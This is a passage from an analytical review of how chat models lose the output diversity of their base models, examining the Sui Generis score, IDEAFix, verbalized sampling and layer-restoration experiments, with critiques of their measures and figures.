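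To measure such repetition, the researchers cut a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. At each break, they had a model write 20 alternative continuations from the story so far. GPT-4 then judged whether the plot of a later segment appeared in each continuation, ignoring details such as names. If p_ij is the share of continuations written after segment j that contain the plot of segment i, the segment's score is

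SG_i = Σ_j λ^j × (−ln p_ij) / Σ_j λ^j, with λ = 0.9 and j running from 1 to i − 1.

They call this the Sui Generis score, and a higher score means a more unusual plot element. The weights λ^j shrink as j grows, so an element's score drops more if the model predicts it from the first few lines than if the model predicts it only after most of the story.

Xu and colleagues scored human stories for 50 prompts from the Reddit collection WritingPrompts and 50 plot summaries of television episodes. They compared these with stories that GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 3 70B wrote from the same starting points. Human stories scored significantly higher in both collections. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations used to score Llama's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts. These increases were small compared with the gap of more than 6 points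 between people and Llama, so the two models shared many of their stock plots.

On 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's judgments of whether the plots matched correlated with people's judgments at 0.85, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity and 0.33 for Self-BLEU. On nine of Llama's stories, the scores correlated at 0.55 with four readers' ratings of how surprising each segment was.

The score is unstable for rare plot elements. An element that appears in one of 20 continuations contributes −ln(0.05), or 3.0. If it appears in none, −ln(0) is infinite, so the calculation needs a floor. The highest scores in the paper's examples are 13.82, which is −ln(0.000001), so the researchers apparently replaced zero with one in a million. Twenty continuations are too few to establish that an element is that rare, since one with a true probability of 5% has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of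 them.

The researchers showed the effect in an experiment where GPT-4 wrote a story piece by piece. For each piece, they generated 100 candidates and kept the one with the highest score. The finished story matched human stories when they scored it with 20 continuations. With 100 continuations, it scored 3.8, while the human story for the same prompt scored 10.2.

The comparison also favours human stories, because models wrote all the continuations. A twist that half of all Reddit writers would choose gets a high score if GPT-4 never uses it. The study shows that human plots differ from the models' plots, but not how much they differ from one another. If base-model stories replaced the human ones, they too would score as unusual wherever the base model's most common plots differed from the chat model's, even if the base model repeated its plots just as often.

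### A pool of common ideas

In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply a similar comparison to prompting. They wrote 81 short briefs for tasks such as designing an irrigation system or messages for a political campaign, and had five chat models list solutions. The answers to two control prompts formed the pool of common ideas. Another 23 prompts used techniques such as brainstorming, or told the model to sort its ideas into categories and then think of some outside them.

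The researchers measure novelty as an idea's embedding distance from the control pool, and diversity as the average distance between ideas. Rarity is an idea's distance from everything the same model produced for the task under any prompt. The table shows averages over all prompts for four of the models.

| Model | Diversity | Novelty | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.464 | 0.463 | 0.238 |
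| GPT-4o | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.206 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.273 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.403 | 0.509 | 0.226 |

Qwen had the highest novelty of the four models and the lowest diversity, so a ranking by one score would have misled anyone interested in the other. For the other three, the two scores are almost identical, meaning their ideas were about as far from the common pool as from one another. This is roughly what one would expect if the special prompts had hardly moved their ideas away from the pool.

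Carichon and colleagues report that simple prompting strategies can make solutions more original, but that the models' outputs remain homogeneous. Their comparison may understate the gain because one of the control prompts already asks for "as many diverse and creative solutions as possible". Comparing against solutions from a plain request would show more clearly how far a prompt moves a model from its defaults.

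### What novelty adds to a base-chat comparison

A prompt can raise a chat model's diversity by eliciting more clichés. Suppose a plain request produces two images for time and a new prompt produces six, but all six are among the ten most common images in human writing. The prompt has tripled the number of ideas, but none of them is fresh. If a quarter of the base model's usable answers fall outside those ten images, the prompt has restored the amount of variety but none of the unusual material, which only a novelty measure would show.

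The pool of common ideas for such a test should not come from the base model or the chat model, since each looks unoriginal when compared with its own answers. Human answers from before 2022 are the best source. Researchers can use a second pool, of the chat model's answers without the prompt, to check whether the prompt moved the model away from its defaults. To learn whether it moved towards the base model, they still have to compare the two models' ideas directly.

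Three problems limit what novelty scores can show. The first is that nobody outside the companies can search the training data of most commercial models, so n-gram tests have to use public web text instead. A match shows that the phrase already existed, but a phrase with no match may still have come from the training data. The conflict over the Creativity Index suggests that using web text in place of the training data might even change whether post-training seems to raise or lower originality.

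Memorised text is a particular risk with base models, which may recite a published poem when asked to continue one. Five recited poems are well written and differ in wording, meaning and ideas, so every diversity measure would count them as good, varied answers. Retention would then be low partly because the chat model recites less. Matches of four to six words are too short to identify recitation, because they are common in ordinary prose. Researchers should search for much longer matches, perhaps 20 words or more, and report the base model's diversity with and without the answers that contain them.

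A base model's prompt affects how much the model copies. Davydov and colleagues found that SmolLM models stayed closer to their training data when they wrote without any context than when they continued the first 1,000 tokens of a human document.

Reference pools also go out of date as models change. In Schaeffer and colleagues' two samples of metaphors about time, a sculptor was the second most common image in the newer answers but much rarer in the older ones. A pool of common images from the older answers might have omitted the sculptor, and the newer models' cliché would then have counted as novel. Human-written pools go out of date too, since people read and imitate what models write, and published reference answers can end up in later training data. A novelty score should therefore be reported with the date of its pool, and two models' scores are comparable only if they use the same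 pool.

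## Tests of prompted chat models against their base models

Few published tests compare a base model with a prompted chat model on the same task. The best known is by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who introduced verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers in one reply, each with a stated probability. They report that this prompt kept 66.8% of a base model's diversity on a poem task, while a plain request kept 23.8%. They argue that the prompt works by undoing what preference training did to the base model's probabilities.

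### Why a prompt might undo the sharpening

Zhang, Yu and colleagues model preference training as raising each answer's base-model probability to a power γ and favouring better answers:

chat(y | x) ∝ base(y | x)^γ × exp(quality(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Here α is the strength of people's preference for typical text, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

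Raising probabilities to a power keeps their order and can be reversed. For example, if three equally good images for time have base-model probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, γ = 3 changes them to about 78%, 17% and 5%. Taking cube roots and rescaling restores the original probabilities. If the answers differ in quality, the reverse step gives base(y | x) × exp(quality / (α + β)), which still favours better answers. Undoing the sharpening would therefore keep some of what the model learned about quality.

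However, nobody can apply that reverse step to every possible poem, and drawing more samples is a poor substitute. If the base model gives one answer with 50% probability and another with 1%, a chat model with γ = 3 gives the first 125,000 times as often as the second. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore change the prompt.

Their proof considers the extreme case of a chat model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. When asked for a joke, it always tells the same one. When asked for five jokes, it always writes the same five, so a user who picks one at random gets each a fifth of the time. If the reply also states a probability for each joke, the user can pick according to those probabilities. Picking this way from a reply that listed every possible joke with its base-model probability would reproduce the base model's distribution exactly.

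The proof shows that such a reply could contain the base model's distribution, but it assumes that the chat model writes accurate numbers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect some error in practice. The proof also does little to explain their results on poems, stories and jokes, because the diversity score there weights all listed answers equally, whatever their stated probabilities. The theory therefore implies that verbalized sampling should do no better there than an ordinary list. Zhang, Yu and colleagues add, in the abstract of the version presented at the ICML 2026 conference, that the prompt relieves the pressure to produce a single typical answer, which is a plausible explanation but applies to any list.

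The strength of the sharpening is also uncertain. The estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, come from a regression on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For replies of 100 tokens, 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of 0.0057 in the formula. If β is 0.1, γ is then about 1.06, not 6.7. Whole replies can differ by tens of units of log-probability, so an exponent of 1.06 still matters, but it is far too small to cause total collapse.

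In a second check on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred reply a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence that people prefer typical text, because the check did not control for quality and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets.

### The poem test

For the poem task, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 100 poems from the website PoemHunter and had models continue each from its opening. They collected 30 continuations per poem. With verbalized sampling, these came from six replies of five continuations each. The diversity score is the mean cosine distance between the continuations' embeddings, expressed as a percentage, with all embeddings from one OpenAI model.

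The base-model comparison used the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3. Elsewhere, the paper reports results on the same task for Llama-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model, which allows a second, rough comparison. The last column gives each score divided by the base model's score.

| Model | Prompt | Diversity | Share of base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B base | not applicable | 45.4% | 100% |
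| Tulu, after SFT | Direct | 20.8% | 46% |
| Tulu, after DPO | Direct | 10.8% | 24% |
| Tulu, after DPO | Verbalized sampling | about 30% | 67% |
| Llama-Instruct | Direct | 12.4% | 27% |
| Llama-Instruct | List | 24.2% | 53% |
| Llama-Instruct | Verbalized sampling | 28.0% | 62% |

Two separately trained chat models reached about the same level, so the Tulu result probably wasn't specific to one training recipe. But both models were trained from the same base model, and both shares depend on the same 45.4% figure.

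Under verbalized sampling, Tulu scored about 30% for diversity after every stage of post-training. The DPO version was therefore more varied with this prompt than the SFT version was with a plain request, which scored 20.8%. The theory does not predict this, because Tulu's preference training started from the SFT model, and undoing that training should restore diversity to 20.8% at most. Something else must account for the rest, and the obvious candidate is that a model writing a list has its earlier poems in context and can avoid repeating them.

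Llama-Instruct's gain also came with a drop in a judge's quality score for its poems, from 48.7 with a plain request to 41.5 with either a list or verbalized sampling. Overlap in wording, measured by ROUGE-L, hardly changed (21.6 with a plain request and 21.9 with verbalized sampling) even though the embedding score more than doubled, so measuring only wording would have missed the prompt's effect.

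### How firm is 66.8%?

The denominator, 45.4%, is a single score for one way of running the base model. Even base models can collapse under an assistant-style prompt, and they can also drift off task. The sample request is an instruction, "Please write a poem starting with the line", which a base model could easily continue with something other than a poem. Off-task text would raise the denominator and make retention look too low. In Shypula and colleagues' story test, this base model scored far lower for quality than the model trained with the full Tulu recipe, so some of its variety on poems may also be variety that few readers would want.

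The temperature could have the opposite effect, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues used 0.7 throughout, which narrows a base model's answers. It also narrows the chat model's answers, so the net effect on retention is hard to predict.

The use of lists can explain only part of the increase in diversity. Thirty poems form 435 pairs, and with six lists of five, only 60 of those pairs come from the same list. Even if every pair within a list had the maximum distance of 100%, pairs from different lists would need an average distance of about 19% to bring the overall score to 30%. That 19% is well above the 10.8% for direct prompting. So if people each received one random poem from their own list, their poems would vary more than if each person had asked for one poem directly, and would have at least 42% of the base model's diversity. If pairs within a list were twice as far apart as pairs from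 different lists, which seems more realistic, that share would be about 59%.

The choice of measure matters more. The next table shows retention recalculated with the other embedding scores, assuming that every pair among the 30 poems has the average similarity.

| Measure | Base | Verbalized sampling | Direct | Retention, verbalized | Retention, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine distance | 0.454 | 0.303 | 0.108 | 67% | 24% |
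| Vendi Score | 8.7 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 56% | 23% |
| Vendi Score minus 1 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 51% | 13% |
| Effective rank | 29 | 29 | 29 | 100% | 100% |

From the same poems, one could claim that verbalized sampling kept either two thirds of the base model's variety or only half. The equal-similarity assumption probably makes the Vendi Scores too high, since near-duplicates would lower them. For example, if the six lists repeated one another's poems, the prompted model's score would be below 4.9.

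The score is also adjustable. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to give only responses with a stated probability below some threshold, diversity rose as the threshold fell from 1 to 0.001. If changing one number in the prompt can raise retention, the score partly reflects how far the model goes when asked for unusual answers. Matching the base model's 45.4% this way would not mean that the prompt had restored the base model's poems.

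### What the stated probabilities add

The closest comparison for verbalized sampling is prompting for a list without probabilities. The table gives averages across the models that Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested on each task. The first three rows are embedding distances, and the fourth is the share of known correct answers that appeared in 100 tries at questions such as "Name a US state".

| Task | Direct | List | In-context regeneration | Verbalized sampling |
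|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 14.9% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 26.0% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 57.6% | 62.5% |
| Questions with many answers | 10% | 64% | 51% | 67% |

An ordinary list accounted for about 60% of the gain on stories, two thirds on poems, nearly 90% on jokes and 95% on the questions. Verbalized sampling had a higher average than the list in every row, but it didn't do better for every model. OpenAI's o3 wrote slightly more varied poems with a list (26.8%) than with verbalized sampling (26.0%).

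The remaining lead may not come entirely from the probabilities. The list prompt specified a plain list of strings, while the probability prompt specified a structured record of each response and included the phrase "the full distribution". Either difference could change what a model writes. Testing this would require a third prompt with the same format and wording as the probability prompt, but with a meaningless number in place of the probability.

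When a question has only a few valid answers, asking a model to list them can be enough to get most of them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* asked 18 models to list as many valid answers as possible. On 23 questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the countries of North America, the best model found 96.9% of the answers, and choosing a model at random for each question gave 92.7%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested how asking for lists affects randomness by having models roll a six-sided die 600 times, with either one or five rolls per request. With one roll per request, Gemini 2.5 Pro rolled a 4 297 times. With five, four of the faces came up exactly 120 times each, and the other two came up 117 times and 3 times. Almost every list must have contained the same five different numbers, whereas five rolls of a fair die avoid a repeat only 9% of the time.

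Verbalized sampling made Gemini's totals for each die face more even. Their divergence from a fair die was 0.014 (0 is a perfect match), compared with 0.159 for lists and 0.753 for separate requests. Stating probabilities seemed to help here because it stopped the model from leaving out the same face every time. But the totals don't show whether the rolls within each reply were independent.

### What human raters saw

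People also rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Model | Direct | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Qwen3 235B | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Readers also noticed the extra variety. The stated probabilities made more difference in the ratings than in the embeddings, at least for stories, where a plain list barely helped. However, each average comes from only 30 pairs, all from a single model, and most pairs had only one rater. Raters compared stories by plot and jokes by setup and punchline. They compared poems by the rhythm and imagery of the first two stanzas, and agreed only moderately on these. The poem ratings therefore measure style and cannot show whether the prompt produced more ideas.

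None of the ratings covers a base model. The rating of 2.39 for poems, between "somewhat similar" and "somewhat dissimilar", would be much more informative if someone had rated pairs of on-task base-model poems on the same scale.

Average quality fell only slightly as variety increased. The judge's score dropped from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories and from 84.0 to 82.8 for jokes. Accuracy on short factual questions stayed about the same, and models still refused over 97% of harmful requests. The extra variety was also sometimes useful. Other models trained on 1,000 maths questions written with each prompt had an average test accuracy of 30.6% for direct prompting, 34.3% for lists and 36.1% for verbalized sampling.

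### Do the stated probabilities match the base model's?

The theory predicts that a prompted chat model will give answers with the same probabilities as its base model, which is a stronger claim than that the two will have a similar amount of variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested the stronger claim with the request "Name a US state". They had GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet list every possible answer with its probability, and averaged the numbers over ten replies. Neither model has a public base version, so their stand-in for the base model's probabilities was how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of roughly 900 million web documents.

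They scored the match with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

| | Direct | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.89 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.16 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

With direct prompting, Claude answered "California" 95% of the time and named only three states in 500 tries. The formula gives infinity if a possible answer never appears, so the huge scores for direct prompting must depend on whatever small number replaced zero for the missing states. Comparing the other two columns is more informative. A complete list gives every state a probability of 2%, and the stated probabilities removed about 70% of the mismatch that this left.

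This is good evidence that chat models have learned roughly how often people write about each state, but much weaker evidence about base models. The name counts include uses that have nothing to do with the question. New York ranks first in the corpus and Washington third, ahead of Texas, presumably because Washington is also the name of a city and a president. A base model prompted with "Name a US state" would probably not answer "Washington" that often. A chat model that matches the counts may therefore be reproducing word frequencies instead of its base model's distribution of answers.

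The test also scored the probabilities stated in the reply rather than the answers people would receive. Someone who takes the first state on the list doesn't benefit from accurate probabilities for the others. To benefit, a user or a program has to draw an answer at random according to the stated probabilities.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept on a simple task. With an open model, a researcher could run a more direct version by comparing the base model's probability for each state under several prompts with the numbers its chat version generates.

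### Putting base-model layers back

If a prompt recovered everything that post-training had suppressed, restoring parts of the base model should add nothing under the same prompt. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, though for a different purpose. They took three chat models and restored the base model's weights in one continuous block of layers, without further training.

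To choose the block, they asked each hybrid for a random digit or letter within a given range. They kept only hybrids whose total probability of valid answers was at least 90% of the chat model's, then picked the block that spread the probability most evenly. The chosen block had 6 layers for Llama 3.1 8B, 16 for Qwen2.5 7B and 11 for Gemma 2 9B. For comparison, they merged the whole models as a weighted average of the base and chat weights.

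The table shows the share of known correct answers that each version found for 40 questions with many correct answers. Every version gave 128 answers per question, either in separate replies or, with verbalized sampling, in 32 replies of four answers each.

| Model | Prompt | Chat model | Merged | Layers restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | 20.4% | 28.5% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verbalized sampling | 36.5% | 37.1% | 64.3% |
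| Qwen2.5 7B | Direct | 8.6% | 12.4% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Verbalized sampling | 24.8% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Direct | 9.6% | 12.1% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Verbalized sampling | 19.2% | 19.4% | 36.3% |

Verbalized sampling roughly doubled or tripled the number of answers the chat models found. Restoring layers increased the number further under the same prompt, and for Llama and Gemma, the restored models found more answers with a plain request than the chat models did with verbalized sampling. Evidently, either these chat models could produce more answers than verbalized sampling elicited, or they had lost answers that the restored layers brought back. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

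Merging helped with a plain request but added almost nothing under verbalized sampling for Llama and Gemma. The prompt and the merged weights may have recovered the same answers.

The entropy of the correct answers suggests why the prompt fell short. A model that wrote the same four answers in all 32 replies would have an effective number of 4. The average entropy gives an effective number of about 5.2 for Gemma's chat version, 5.9 for Qwen's and 7.5 for Llama's, so Gemma was writing much the same list each time. With layers restored, the numbers were 7.8 for Gemma, 7.2 for Qwen and 14.8 for Llama.

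These models are small, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that verbalized sampling helps larger models more. Asking for four answers at a time, instead of the 20 they used for similar questions, may also have made the prompt less effective. With a larger model and longer lists, restored layers might add less to what prompting achieves.

The hybrids are also not base models, and the results include no base-model scores, so retention is unknown. The extra variety may not come from the base model, because disrupting a network can also make its output more varied. When Zhang, Wang and Soh restored the same number of layers at the end of Qwen's stack, the entropy of its correct answers more than doubled, but the share of correct answers fell from 99.9% to 69.5%. The block they chose avoided most of this loss of accuracy. Under verbalized sampling, the share of correct answers fell by three percentage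 points for Llama and about one for the other two models.

The tests also covered poems, stories and jokes, but only with plain requests. On average, restoring layers raised embedding distance by 42.5% and lowered quality by 2.1%, while merging raised distance by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. These averages are approximate. Qwen's printed scores for poems and stories are identical for all three versions, which is probably a copying error.

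### Letting the base model write some of the words

Wang and colleagues, whose method switches between a base model and its chat version within an answer, first ran a small test of the two Llama 3 8B models, each used alone. They drew ten answers per model to each WildChat request in a set and grouped them by the *NoveltyBench* method. The base model averaged 8.13 groups and the chat model 2.58, so the chat model retained 32% of the base model's diversity when given a plain request. A reward model gave the base model's answers an average score of 1.28 and the chat model's 7.62, so many of the base model's extra groups were probably of little use.

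In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues plotted diversity against quality and recorded which method supplied each of the best available combinations. Switching between the models supplied 32.7% of them, and the better of two prompting methods, in-context regeneration and paraphrased requests, supplied 2.4%. The comparison was uneven because switching has a threshold that can be varied to produce a whole curve of combinations, while a prompt without such a setting produces a single point. The low percentage therefore does not mean that the prompts worked badly. The comparison did not include verbalized sampling.

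Four expert annotators compared answers from the switching method with answers from the ordinary chat model. They judged the switching method's answers more varied in 79% of comparisons on NoveltyBench prompts and 64% on WildChat, and rated their quality higher on both. At least some of the base model's variety therefore remains when a chat model guides the text.

The base model seems essential to this result. When Wang and colleagues applied the same switching rule to two different chat models, the pair supplied only 5.7% of the best combinations, compared with 50.9% for a base model and its chat version. This shows that the base model has useful variety, but it is little evidence of how much of that variety remains in the chat model, because the switching method can take it from the base model. Measuring what remains requires running the chat model by itself under the best available prompts.

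### Models without a public base version

Seven of the ten chat models in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' main experiments are closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and outsiders cannot run their base versions. The experiments show that verbalized sampling gives more variety than a plain request for these seven models, but outsiders cannot calculate what share of the base models' diversity is retained without measuring the base models.

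The missing models may also matter most. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that their prompts increased diversity 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones, but they compared only two pairs of closed models, GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger chat models might retain more of their base models' diversity, or their base models might have more diversity to restore.

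An open base model is a poor substitute for a closed one. Fortier and colleagues found that even open base models of similar size differ in which metaphors they produce most often. A closed model's base version could be more or less varied than any open one.

Chat models can also be compared with people. In one experiment, Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models play people deciding how much to donate to a charity, then compared the amounts with real participants' donations. The mismatch between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.39 with direct prompting, 0.29 with a list and 0.20 with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model trained on the human conversations scored 0.12. These results are evidence that verbalized sampling makes simulated people more realistic. But the base model may not have matched people either, so a chat model can become more like people without becoming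 more like its base model.

The companies could fill this gap without releasing any weights by running their own base models on a public set of questions, using several prompts, and publishing the answers. Outside researchers could then score those answers alongside the chat model's, check how many were usable, and see whether a prompt had brought back the base model's ideas or only a similar amount of variety.
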